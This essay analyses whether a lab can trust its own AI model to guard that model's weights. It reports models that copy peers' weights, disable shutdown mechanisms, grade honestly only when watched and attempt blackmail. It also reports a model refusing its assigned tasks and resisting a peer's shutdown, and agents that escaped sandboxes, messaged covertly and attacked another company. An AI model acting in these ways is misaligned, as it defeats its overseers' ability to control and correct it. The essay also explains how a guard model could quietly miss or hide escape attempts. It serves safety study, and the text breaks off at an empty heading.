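# Using a frontier AI model to protect its own weights from self-exfiltration

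## The security jobs labs give their own models, and what self-exfiltration is

Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, have begun to use those models to defend their own computer systems. OpenAI's models already sort its security alerts, check its new code and search for holes in its defences. Anthropic plans to have AI review the records of all its critical development work. These defences also protect the models themselves, which are stored as files on a lab's servers. When the threat is a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, the question is mostly whether the models are competent enough to stop it. Self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of the lab, raises a further question because the model defending the system may be the same one that is trying to get out.

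### Weights, and why a copy is enough

A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research institute RAND (2024), focuses on weights because they are the product of nearly everything expensive about a model, including computing power, training data and improvements in method. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and, according to RAND, needs only the model's architecture and computers to run it on. The architecture is the structure the numbers fit into, and the thief might be able to infer it from the weights. RAND estimated that running the model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Newer models have long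 since overtaken the ones behind these figures, but the reason to steal weights is still that they cost a great deal to make and little to use.

The developer also loses control over a copy of the model that runs on someone else's computers. The logs, the filters on dangerous requests, the bans on abusive accounts and the off switch are all separate from the model and run on the developer's computers. Whoever runs the copy can leave them out, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

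The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident in which access to Anthropic's models leaked but the weights did not. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The path stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of receiving an outside tip in April 2026. If the contractors had held the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their use of the models.

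The defender does have one advantage. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, and RAND expected this to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Unlike an architecture, the weights are too large for an engineer to memorise.

### Theft, self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment

In weight theft, people inside or outside a lab copy weights out of it. In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights to a place its developer does not control, or gets someone or something else to copy them there. A model that talked an employee into copying its weights out would count as exfiltrating itself. In a rogue internal deployment, a model runs on its developer's own computers without permission or oversight, so its weights need not leave the lab.

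An egress limit, which caps the data that can leave a network, hinders both a human thief and a self-exfiltrating model, because either would have to move terabytes of weights out. It does nothing to stop a rogue internal deployment, in which the model stays inside the network.

Researchers have discussed testing for self-exfiltration since at least 2023, when Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, published the post *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*. Projects to measure risky abilities in language models had recently begun, and Leike's list of these abilities included replicating autonomously, helping to develop weapons, doing machine-learning research, persuading people, finding and exploiting security holes, and understanding one's own situation. The post's title added self-exfiltration to them. A model that can find security holes, persuade people and understand where it is running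 has much of what it would need to escape. Leike was writing about what a model could do if it tried, and separate evidence is needed to tell whether any model would try.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted *SL5 Standard for AI Security* to protect AI labs against the most capable states. They classify models that may sabotage research or exfiltrate themselves as "a distinct form of insider threat". They expect defences against states to cover much of this threat too, but their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

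*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should work on first. They ranked studying "AI self-attacks", in which a model attacks the infrastructure that hosts it, fifth for cost-effectiveness but not among the top ten for importance. Ninth for importance was mathematical proof that certain dangerous actions cannot happen, with unauthorised exfiltration as the example.

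### How well labs protect weights

RAND's study also supplied the scale people now use to grade weight security. Each of its five security levels is defined by the attackers a system can probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most professionals who attack opportunistically. SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, and SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the few most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5.

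There is little public evidence of how secure labs are in 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from that year, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, but this is an outsider's estimate, not an audit. The commentary credits Anthropic with some steps towards SL4, such as allowing only approved programs to run and limiting outgoing bandwidth. However, Anthropic enforces the bandwidth limit in the network, while SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware.

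Anthropic's own claims are consistent with the estimate. In its report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic says its weight security protects against non-state attackers. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), a public list of goals, describes the company as "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but adds that the company cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

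The higher levels depend heavily on isolation, or running models on networks with no outside connection. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". Thiergart and colleagues want to make SL5 available to labs by 2028 or 2029.

RAND designed these levels around human attackers. Many of the measures that slow down a disgruntled employee would also slow down a model, but a lab's level does not establish how secure the lab is against its own model, especially if the lab has asked that model to help run its security.

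### The public record on stolen weights

RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites the leaks of Meta's language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

The lapses at OpenAI and Anthropic that have since become public concern other things. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology. It also lists three incidents at Anthropic in 2026: a misconfiguration in March that revealed Mythos Preview early, the accidental exposure of its coding tool's source code later that month, and unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a contractor in April. The April incident appears to be the one involving the API key. According to The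 Next Web, nobody took weights or breached Anthropic's core networks in that incident.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *But have the weights left the server* knew of no disclosure that anyone, including OpenAI's own models, had taken the company's weights. This is weak evidence, since it is a single forum comment and concerns only what OpenAI has disclosed, and a well-executed theft might leave nothing to disclose. RAND noted that most advanced intruders go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of a confirmed theft since the early leaks is therefore only mildly reassuring.

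Disclosure rules could improve the record. In its Advanced AI Framework, a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommends that unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights count as a "critical safety incident". The definition does not specify who exfiltrates the weights, so it would cover self-exfiltration by a model as well as theft by people.

### The jobs

An instance is one running copy of a model, and thousands of instances can share the same weights. A guard is an instance with a security duty. *The Defender's Window*, by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, is the fullest public description of what guards do at a leading lab. Brockman wrote it in the weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. His account and Anthropic's published goals cover four kinds of work.

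- Investigating alerts. Security software flags unusual events, and someone has to decide which of them matter. At OpenAI, AI now goes through almost all initial alerts before a human does, and the company is connecting more of them to automatic responses within set bounds, while people keep the decisions with the greatest impact.
- Monitoring other AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own. By January 2027 Anthropic aims to hold central records of all its critical AI development work and to have AI search them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".
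- Reviewing code. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, checks changes to the company's software for vulnerabilities and helps developers fix them before the code goes live.
- Testing and repairing defences. OpenAI's models continuously probe its systems for routes an attacker could take, such as a misconfigured server or an account with more rights than it needs, so that the company can close them first.

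The practice has grown quickly. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (March 2025), an early public statement of it, says the company was using its own AI to protect its "users, systems and intellectual property", which presumably include the weights. OpenAI then described its AI security agents as a supplement to conventional detection and response. Less than a year and a half later, according to Brockman, AI was the first to read nearly every alert.

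In February 2026, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) still listed an assessment of what AI-assisted security tools could do as only a candidate project. The company now also wants to have a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks "with minimal or no human involvement". The attacks in question are customers' misuse of its products, and the first version will cover only some of this misuse.

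### Why labs want models to do this work

Labs give security jobs to their own models partly because there are too many records for people to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic searched records of its models' activity for cases in which a model had reached the open internet. At one minute per transcript, one person reading without a break would need about 915 years.

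Speed is another reason to give models this work. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) finds that AI lets attackers work faster, across more of a target's systems and with fewer resources. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time between discovering a vulnerability and confirming a way to exploit it at 9.7 months in 2022 and 10 hours in 2026. Weekly review meetings are too slow to stop an attacker working at that speed. Brockman's stated goal is to detect and respond "at machine speed".

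Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports a statement in which OpenAI described security teams in general as "outnumbered and under-resourced". Brockman argues that automatic triage spares defenders tedious work and leaves them time for judgement. He also used a model to check his personal website, a simple static site. In about 15 minutes it found 13 problems, many of them probably harmless in isolation, and it fixed them over the following hour. He was vaguely familiar with many of the settings involved but would not have known offhand how to configure them.

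OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models they recommend, which is a reason to discount their recommendations somewhat. In his post, Brockman steers readers towards OpenAI's products, though he adds that there are plenty of competitors. He gives no figure for how often the automatic triage dismisses an alert it should have passed on.

The best measured result comes from a related field. Anthropic built an automated system to find ways past the filters that block help with biological weapons, and compared it with outside researchers who had competed for rewards on the same task. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions on each of three generations of filter, and matched it in the other. It took one to two days, while the human contest took weeks to months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the filters are not the defences around its weights,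 but a gap of that size makes the labs' argument about speed believable.

These are good reasons to use AI in security, and they may well be sufficient against an outside attacker. But they all concern workload, not whether a particular model can be trusted with a particular duty. A model disposed to exfiltrate itself would read alerts just as fast. Brockman wants systems in which several independent controls would have to fail at once before anything catastrophic happened. If one model sorts the alerts, reads the agents' records, checks the code and probes the defences, it is unclear how many independent controls are left. A lab therefore has to decide which of these jobs it can entrust to a model when the weights being protected are the model's own.

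## Why guarding one's own weights is a conflict of interest

A model that guards its own weights can fail to protect them in several ways. It may act on a goal that escaping would serve. It may cover for another instance that is trying to escape. Or it may try its best and still miss something that every copy of the model misses. "Conflict of interest" usually refers to self-interest or favouritism, but an honest oversight can do as much damage, and a lab cannot rule it out by showing that its model means well.

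### Self-interest, covering and shared blind spots

A self-interested guard acts to get the weights out or to avoid being retrained or replaced. Saying that a model "wants" something here means that it tends to bring that thing about when it has the chance, and implies nothing about feelings. This tendency could arise without anything like a survival instinct. *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes how a model could develop it by trying too hard to follow orders. If the model calculates that it has to preserve itself to finish its task, it may prioritize reducing oversight and preventing future updates. The article adds that models inside labs increasingly shape and monitor the development of their successors, so a guard may well come across the plans for its own replacement.

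A model guarding its own weights could help them escape by doing its job slightly badly at the right moment, such as by closing one alert or approving one change, without moving terabytes of data itself. The LessWrong post *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* gives the example of a model that escapes by exploiting its role in shaping the security code meant to keep it inside. As a minimum remedy, the post proposes that companies log all internal use of their frontier models and search the logs for signs of scheming. That seems sensible, but if another instance of the same model does the searching, it has the same conflict of interest.

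A guard could cover for another instance of the same model. Suppose that a coding agent tries to set up a rogue internal deployment, and the guard reading its records marks the session as harmless. A human accomplice would usually expect a share of the proceeds, but the guard needs none, because the rogue copy runs on the guard's own weights and would presumably pursue the same aims. The two instances don't have to exchange messages either. They will tend to reason alike about the same situation, so the guard can recognise what the agent is doing and let it pass. Researchers have begun to test whether models behave like this. According to a Reuters report relayed by Transformer, a model OpenAI was using internally left notes "apparently for future versions of itself" on getting free of the company's constraints.

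Two instances of a model can miss the same flaw without intending to, because they learned from the same data and have the same gaps in what they know. If one writes code with a subtle flaw and the other reviews it, the flawed code may well look as natural to the reviewer as it did to the writer. A commenter on *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* observed that models improving code sometimes remove essential features, and would not be surprised if some security checks disappeared in the same way.

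For this reason, evidence of a model's good intentions is not enough to show that it would guard its weights reliably. Even if a lab could prove that its model had no tendency to escape or to shield its copies, the model's blind spots would remain. An intelligence service that found one could get past every guard that shared it.

### How much a second check adds

A lab that worries about one guard's mistakes will naturally add another guard. How much this helps depends on how often the two miss the same cases. Let p₁ be the share of real attempts that the first check misses and p₂ the share that the second check misses. Let r be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if a miss by one check tells us nothing about whether the other missed the same attempt, and 1 if the two always miss the same attempts. Then

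P(both miss) = p₁·p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁·p₂ is the probability that both checks miss if they are independent. The rest of the formula is the covariance, which measures how much the misses tend to occur together. If each check misses 10% of attempts, the product is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09, so both miss with probability 0.01 + 0.09r.

| Correlation r | Both checks miss | Missed out of 1,000 real attempts | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
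|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 0% |

At r = 1, the lab is paying for a second check that catches nothing the first one misses. Improving both checks helps less if the correlation stays the same. With r at 0.5 and both miss rates halved to 5%, the pair still misses about 2.6% of attempts, which is worse than two independent checks that each miss 10%. When the two miss rates differ, r cannot reach 1, but in the worst case the weaker check still misses everything the stronger one misses and so adds nothing.

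Two honest copies of a model can have r below 1. They may have different instructions or see different parts of the record, and their output is partly random, so one will sometimes catch what the other let through. A lab can measure r for honest copies, as researchers have done for pairs of different models.

A deliberate pact is much harder to measure. If the copies share a policy of letting their own weights escape, the second guard will deliberately allow whatever the first one deliberately allowed. In those cases they behave as if r were 1, however independent they are elsewhere, and an average over all cases can hide this almost completely. Suppose a lab tests two guards on 1,000 attempts, 990 by outsiders and 10 by the model itself. Each guard misses 10% of the outsiders' attempts, independently of the other, and both deliberately allow all 10 of the model's. Each guard then misses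 109 attempts, and they miss about 20 in common, so the correlation is only 0.08. The guards would look nearly independent to the lab, even though neither had stopped any of the model's own attempts.

To detect collusion between the guard and the model it guards, the lab would have to examine the model's own exfiltration attempts separately from other attempts. Real ones are presumably rare, so the lab would have to stage some, and a capable guard might recognise that they were staged.

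### The auditor's self-review threat

Accountants have written rules for a similar problem. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) lists five kinds of threat to an accountant's judgement in its *Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025). Two of these, advocacy and intimidation, have no obvious bearing on a model guarding its own weights, but the other three closely match ways the guard could fail.

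- A self-interest threat is the danger that a financial or other interest will improperly influence the accountant.
- A familiarity threat is the danger that a long or close relationship will make the accountant too sympathetic to someone's interests, or "too accepting of their work".
- A self-review threat is the danger that the accountant will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement or piece of work on which the present task relies.

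The definition of self-review covers earlier work by the accountant and by anyone else in the same firm. Two accountants in a firm differ in their training and past mistakes, while two instances of the same model do not, so an instance that reviews another's code is arguably closer to reviewing its own work than an accountant who reviews a colleague's. The definition also does not depend on dishonesty. An honest auditor who checks figures she prepared may still read them as she did the first time.

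The code does not let accountants judge their own independence. A threat is acceptable only if a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the accountant still complies with the profession's principles. Otherwise, the accountant must remove the cause of the threat, apply safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level, or give up the work. IESBA accepts that in some situations giving up the work is the only option. The code also disqualifies people who held certain roles, regardless of their honesty. For example, someone who was a director of a client during the period under review may not join the team that gives assurance on that period. By the same reasoning, a lab's confidence in its own model would not be enough to clear the model for a security duty.

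### Robert Hanssen and the search for the mole

Robert Hanssen was an FBI agent who spied for the Soviet Union and later Russia, on and off, from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. He spent most of his career in Soviet counterintelligence, where his work included looking for spies. In 1987 he became a supervisor in the Soviet Analytical Unit at FBI headquarters. According to the publisher's description of David Wise's book *Spy*, he directed a study of moles in the FBI while he alone knew that he was the mole. An extract on Random House's website describes two analysts who searched the debriefings of Soviet defectors for a pattern that might point to a current spy. They shared a cubicle with the supervisor who oversaw the study. The extract does not name him, but the description fits Hanssen.

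Most of the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's 674-page *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) was still classified when the office released a 31-page public summary. The summary mentions no role for Hanssen in any search for a mole, but it describes a two-year study of old allegations that is probably the one he directed. The team took the leads in chronological order. By late 1988 it had analysed only those from the 1950s and 1960s, and the FBI abandoned the project in the summer of 1989, before the team reached the bureau's recent losses. The Inspector General does not blame Hanssen for this. The outcome would have suited a guilty supervisor, but honest studies also run slowly, so the outcome alone cannot show whether he interfered. Similarly, if a model guarding its own weights passed over an alert, the lab could not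 tell from that alone whether the model had done so deliberately.

Hanssen also used his position to check whether he was under suspicion. He searched the FBI's case system for his own name and address and for the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. In 1999 he found the investigation into his own spying, which was then focused on an innocent CIA officer, and decided to warn the KGB. The system could record each user's searches, but the FBI reviewed those records only after an allegation of wrongdoing.

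In the early 1990s, Hanssen broke into the FBI's computer system and read sensitive files on the hard drives of colleagues and superiors. He grew nervous and reported the break-in himself, as if he had been exposing a flaw in the bureau's security, and nobody questioned it. A model that a lab has asked to probe its systems would have an even better excuse, because breaking in is part of its job.

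The FBI had its own blind spot. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found the bureau reluctant to consider itself as the source of the leaks. In its 1990s search, the bureau pursued the CIA officer intensively but did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any FBI employee. Hanssen was finally exposed by outside evidence, a KGB file that the bureau bought from a Russian source for $7 million. The Inspector General's 21 recommendations include written procedures for recusing employees who may be suspects, and a senior counterespionage post at the FBI that officials from the CIA and other agencies would fill in rotation.

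### Where models differ from auditors and spies

A lab can examine a model far more thoroughly than the FBI could examine an agent. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow while working for the FBI, never took a polygraph test in his 25 years there and went through only one background reinvestigation. A lab can inspect the guard model's weights, reset it to the same starting point and give it the same alert thousands of times with one detail changed. To test directly for a conflict of interest, the lab can tell the guard in half of the runs that the weights at risk belong to a different model, and check whether it is less vigilant when they are its own.

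Repeated trials also let a lab estimate an upper limit on how often a guard fails. If a guard completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, the lab can be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 0.1%. But a guard that handled a million alerts a month could stay below that rate and still fail hundreds of times. More seriously, the guard may be able to detect some difference between a trial and a real opportunity, and then the figure is weak evidence about the cases the lab cares about.

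The comparison with people also understates the problem in one respect, because all copies of a model share one disposition. Nearly all FBI agents were loyal, so if the bureau had reassigned Hanssen's study to a colleague picked at random, that colleague would almost certainly have been honest. A lab that replaces one instance with another gets the same weights and the same tendencies, so recusal in the Inspector General's sense would have to apply to every instance at once. If some circumstance leads one guard to defect, it may lead all the guards on duty to defect together.

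If the disposition shared by all copies of the model is a good one, the lab has thousands of reliable guards. But the lab is then relying on a single judgement about a single set of weights, whereas an organisation of people spreads its trust across many individuals.

### Whether a model has any loyalty to its copies

The worry that a guard would cover for a copy of itself assumes that one instance has some reason to side with another, which may not be true. People protect their friends and relatives because of evolution and a shared past. Two instances share no memories beyond their training. Each starts with its own instructions and stops when its task is done. A guard processes the record of a copy's session like any other text, and the record may not indicate that a copy produced it. A developer can also train a model to report misconduct by anyone, including its copies. On this view,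 a model would report its copies as readily as it would report a stranger.

This may well be true of some models, but it is an empirical claim, and nothing about how language models work guarantees it. Training differs between models, so good behaviour in one version is limited evidence that the next will behave well. Even the same model might report a copy of itself in one setting and protect one in another.

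A guard model does not need to be loyal to a copy to cover for it. If two instances pursue the same aim, each has a reason to help the other towards it even if neither cares what happens to the other. Testing therefore needs to determine whether the guard has aims that a copy's escape would advance, which is harder than determining whether it shows any attachment to its copies.

If a lab found that its model, acting as a guard, reliably reports copies of itself, that would be strong evidence that it does not cover for them. The finding would not show how the guard behaves when its own retraining is at stake, and it would not address flaws that neither copy can detect.

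### Whether a disloyal guard would be dangerous in any job

A sceptic may accept that a model could betray a security duty but still ask why guarding its own weights deserves special treatment. A model misaligned enough to let its weights escape would also be dangerous as a programmer or a researcher. On this view, the lab should fix the model or stop using it, and deciding which jobs to allow it is a distraction.

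Much of this seems right. Transformer cites Anthropic's statement that its model Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code, and describes how a capable model could sabotage research by fudging numbers or hiding inconvenient results. A lab would not be safe if it kept such a model out of security work but used it everywhere else.

However, the chance of a disaster depends both on how likely the model is to attempt something and on how likely the attempt is to go unnoticed. Moving a model between jobs barely changes the first probability but can greatly change the second. An independent guard with a 10% miss rate catches nine in ten attempts by a misaligned coding agent, while a guard that is a copy of the agent and covers for it catches none.

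Security work also gives a model knowledge and authority that most other jobs do not. The model learns where the defences are weak and which alerts people read. It can close an alert or write the summary a human will rely on, and so affect the evidence the lab would use to detect a problem. Leaving the final decision to people does not fully solve this, because the model can influence that decision. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) lists the security infrastructure of frontier labs among five settings where AI influence on human decisions would be especially dire.

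The sceptic also assumes that misalignment is a single quantity, so that a model with enough of it misbehaves everywhere. But a model might be reliable in nearly all its work and fail only when its own continuation is in question. That situation would rarely arise in most jobs, whereas a guard could meet it routinely, in alerts about copied weights and in records of work on its successor. The sceptic's argument also does not address shared blind spots, which even a perfectly aligned model can have.

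## What models have done when they could escape, copy themselves or shield another model

To get its weights out of a lab, a model needs the skill, an opportunity, and a tendency to take that opportunity. Most of the evidence bears on only one or two of these. In staged tests, researchers supply the opportunity, often by leaving a file of weights in a folder the model manages, so the results provide some evidence about tendency but very little about skill. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed a great deal of skill, but they were using it to cheat on a test.

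### Staged tests of self-preservation

In a typical staged test, a model learns during a task that it is about to be shut down or replaced, and has some way to prevent it. Some models have tried to copy their own weights elsewhere. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that leading models attempted blackmail in some experiments.

These results may depend heavily on how the researchers worded the instructions. According to Kahn's summary of research Google DeepMind published in March 2026, the team traced much of the scheming to prompts that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. Without such language, the risk that a model would scheme or commit sabotage to preserve itself fell to almost nothing. The DeepMind team added that businesses almost never write such prompts.

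This fits the mechanism Transformer describes, in which a model preserves itself because it could not otherwise finish its task. It is reassuring about most ordinary uses, but guard models may be an exception, because a lab that asks a model to protect its most valuable files has good reason to stress how much the job matters. The lab would therefore need to test its guard models under the exact instructions they will work with.

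### Peer preservation

"Peer preservation" means a model acting to keep another model from being shut down or deleted. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues, computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, named the behaviour in a study they put online around the end of March 2026.

Their set-up resembles a guard's job. An agent called the critic works for a fictional AI company and either grades another agent's work or manages the server files that hold the other agent's weights. If the critic does its task faithfully, the company will shut the other agent down. The critic is not instructed to prevent the shutdown, and Song told Kahn that the instructions also lacked the goal-stressing language DeepMind had identified.

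*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a LessWrong post that replicates part of the study, describes the scenarios in more detail. In one, the critic summarises a year of financial losses that should earn the other agent a C, which triggers its shutdown. In another, the critic scores 20 of the other agent's outputs, which the researchers designed to fall below the passing mark. One version also gives the critic access to the setting that controls shutdown. Two scenarios involve weights directly. In one, the critic has to move recent files off a server that is about to close, and the other agent's weights are too old to qualify. In the other, the critic has to delete files from a server that holds those weights.

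The researchers also varied the history between the two agents. The critic could learn from a company file or its own stored memory that the peer had been a good collaborator (a trust score of 9.5 out of 10), a mixed one (5.2) or a bad one (2.1).

According to Kahn, all seven models in the study protected their peers at significant rates. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and the Chinese models GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials, and in one case it first altered the file so that the file would qualify for the transfer. Some models inflated peers' scores but graded honestly when they believed people were watching. All seven gave some protection even to peers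 with a bad history, though much less than to trusted ones.

Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, called them unethical, and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. In some cases it tried to talk the user out of going ahead. A lab would not want this in a guard either, but it would know that the guard had not done the job, which it would not know if the guard secretly moved the weights and reported success.

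A peer's presence also affected how the models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average when it knew of a peer, and in 1% when it did not. Testing a model alone may therefore understate how strongly it would resist shutdown among other agents, which is where a guard model would work.

The study's opportunities were artificial, since a real lab does not keep a frontier model's weights as one file that an office assistant can move. The team made the test somewhat more realistic by running the weight-copying scenarios in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two software packages that companies use to build agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied the weights frequently.

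### How well the peer-preservation results hold up

The replication covered five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer history. In most scenarios, *Peer preservation in LLMs* found, as the original had, that models protected peers more when the peers had better histories. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the published figures, but those for Gemini 3 Flash, which had produced one of the most striking original results, differed by more than 20. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash on their own unchanged set-up, their results also differed from those they had published, possibly because Google had changed the model in the meantime.

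Fifty runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If a model's true rate were 50%, fifty runs would usually show a rate between about 36% and 64%. The post claims to confirm only the direction of the effect.

An extension of the experiment replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job if the critic gave a low score. Across four models, the critics protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This counts against the idea that models side with other AIs as such, but it suggests that a guard model may go easy on anyone it has worked well with, which is a concern for a lab choosing a guard. Accountants call this a familiarity threat. If familiarity drives the behaviour, a lab could reduce it by preventing guards from building up a shared history with the agents they watch, though this would help little if the cause were loyalty to AIs in general.

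Other variations gave no simple pattern. When the replication had models reason for longer before acting, Gemini 3 Flash protected its peers more, while Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 protected theirs less. In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models tended to show more of the behaviour than larger ones, though not consistently. The post also reports tests of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three successive stages of the training that shapes its conduct. The combined rate of misbehaviour hardly changed (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1), but the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. These changes might not recur in other models, but a lab that tracked only attempts to copy weights would have concluded that the training was working.

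Nobody knows why the models do this. Song told Kahn that her team didn't know, and the study's possible explanations range from role-playing to an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training to a genuine motive to preserve. The models do seem to detect the conflict with their instructions. In nearly all the runs where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, mentioned the conflict and included a justification. However, a small, cheap model classified the reasoning, and one commenter on the replication found the results very hard to interpret without seeing the transcripts.

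The experiments also involve a peer model that the critic has read about, which is not quite the same as another instance running on the critic's own weights. They show that a model in a guard-like role may protect another model without being told to. No one has measured how often a real guard would protect its own copies.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did so while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it from affecting other systems, and turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking software. The set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, many of which were probably impossible.

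According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May, when agents in training runs lacked files they needed and some began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. By late May, some had used the service to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed. In late June, agents gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet realized that the agents were communicating on a large scale.

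METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the following week. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they had access to about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. By July 8 agents had found a new way to leave messages. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, let one another veto risky steps, and passed their notes to newer agents as their own runs ended.

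About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. That total understates how readily they joined, presumably because many of the others had stopped running by then. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level access to one of its clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running their first command on a single worker to having administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Roughly 95% of the attackers were instances of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were instances of OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

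Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, while investigating an alert about its own systems.

Other developers have had milder incidents. METR cites a report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Agents at Anthropic reportedly escalated their privileges and got onto the internet from a training sandbox, but did not reach the rest of the company's systems.

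### Whether weights were within reach

The events of July 19 on OpenAI's own systems bear more directly on self-exfiltration than the attack on Hugging Face, which took the agents away from OpenAI's weights. OpenAI says agents broke out of their confinement onto the host machine and moved through the environment connected to it. In a separate run, agents from a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. From there they took administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment. They also obtained credentials for the services that manage secrets and identities in OpenAI's cloud, and opened connections that may have exposed a small part of its internal systems to the internet. OpenAI treats these events as separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

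An agent that gains administrator control of a cluster does not necessarily gain access to its weights. Labs usually run the model on one set of machines and the agent's commands on another. An agent that takes over the machine where its commands run would still have to break into the machines that hold its weights, and then get past any limit on outgoing data.

OpenAI's response shows it did not want to rely on this separation. By July 23 it had reported that all workloads using that family of research models were shut down, and it had locked down the models' weights. It later moved the saved versions into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original research locations and began changing the keys protecting them. On July 29 it shut down one more version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic and had evidently been missed in the first sweep. If a lab needs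 six days to find a stray version of its own model during a major incident, it could also have trouble finding a rogue internal deployment.

We cannot infer from the later lockdown of the weights whether agents could have reached them before. METR could not settle the question, because the agreed scope of its investigation ended on July 13 and excluded the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The public evidence suggests that the agents probably could not have reached the weights easily, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this.

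However, an agent would not need the weights to continue its work unsupervised. With valid credentials for the lab's own servers, it could start more sessions of the same model and pass them its notes. METR does not describe any agent doing this, but the agents did collect credentials and leave notes that others used to continue the work, so all the parts of a rogue internal deployment were present.

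### Why the agents did it

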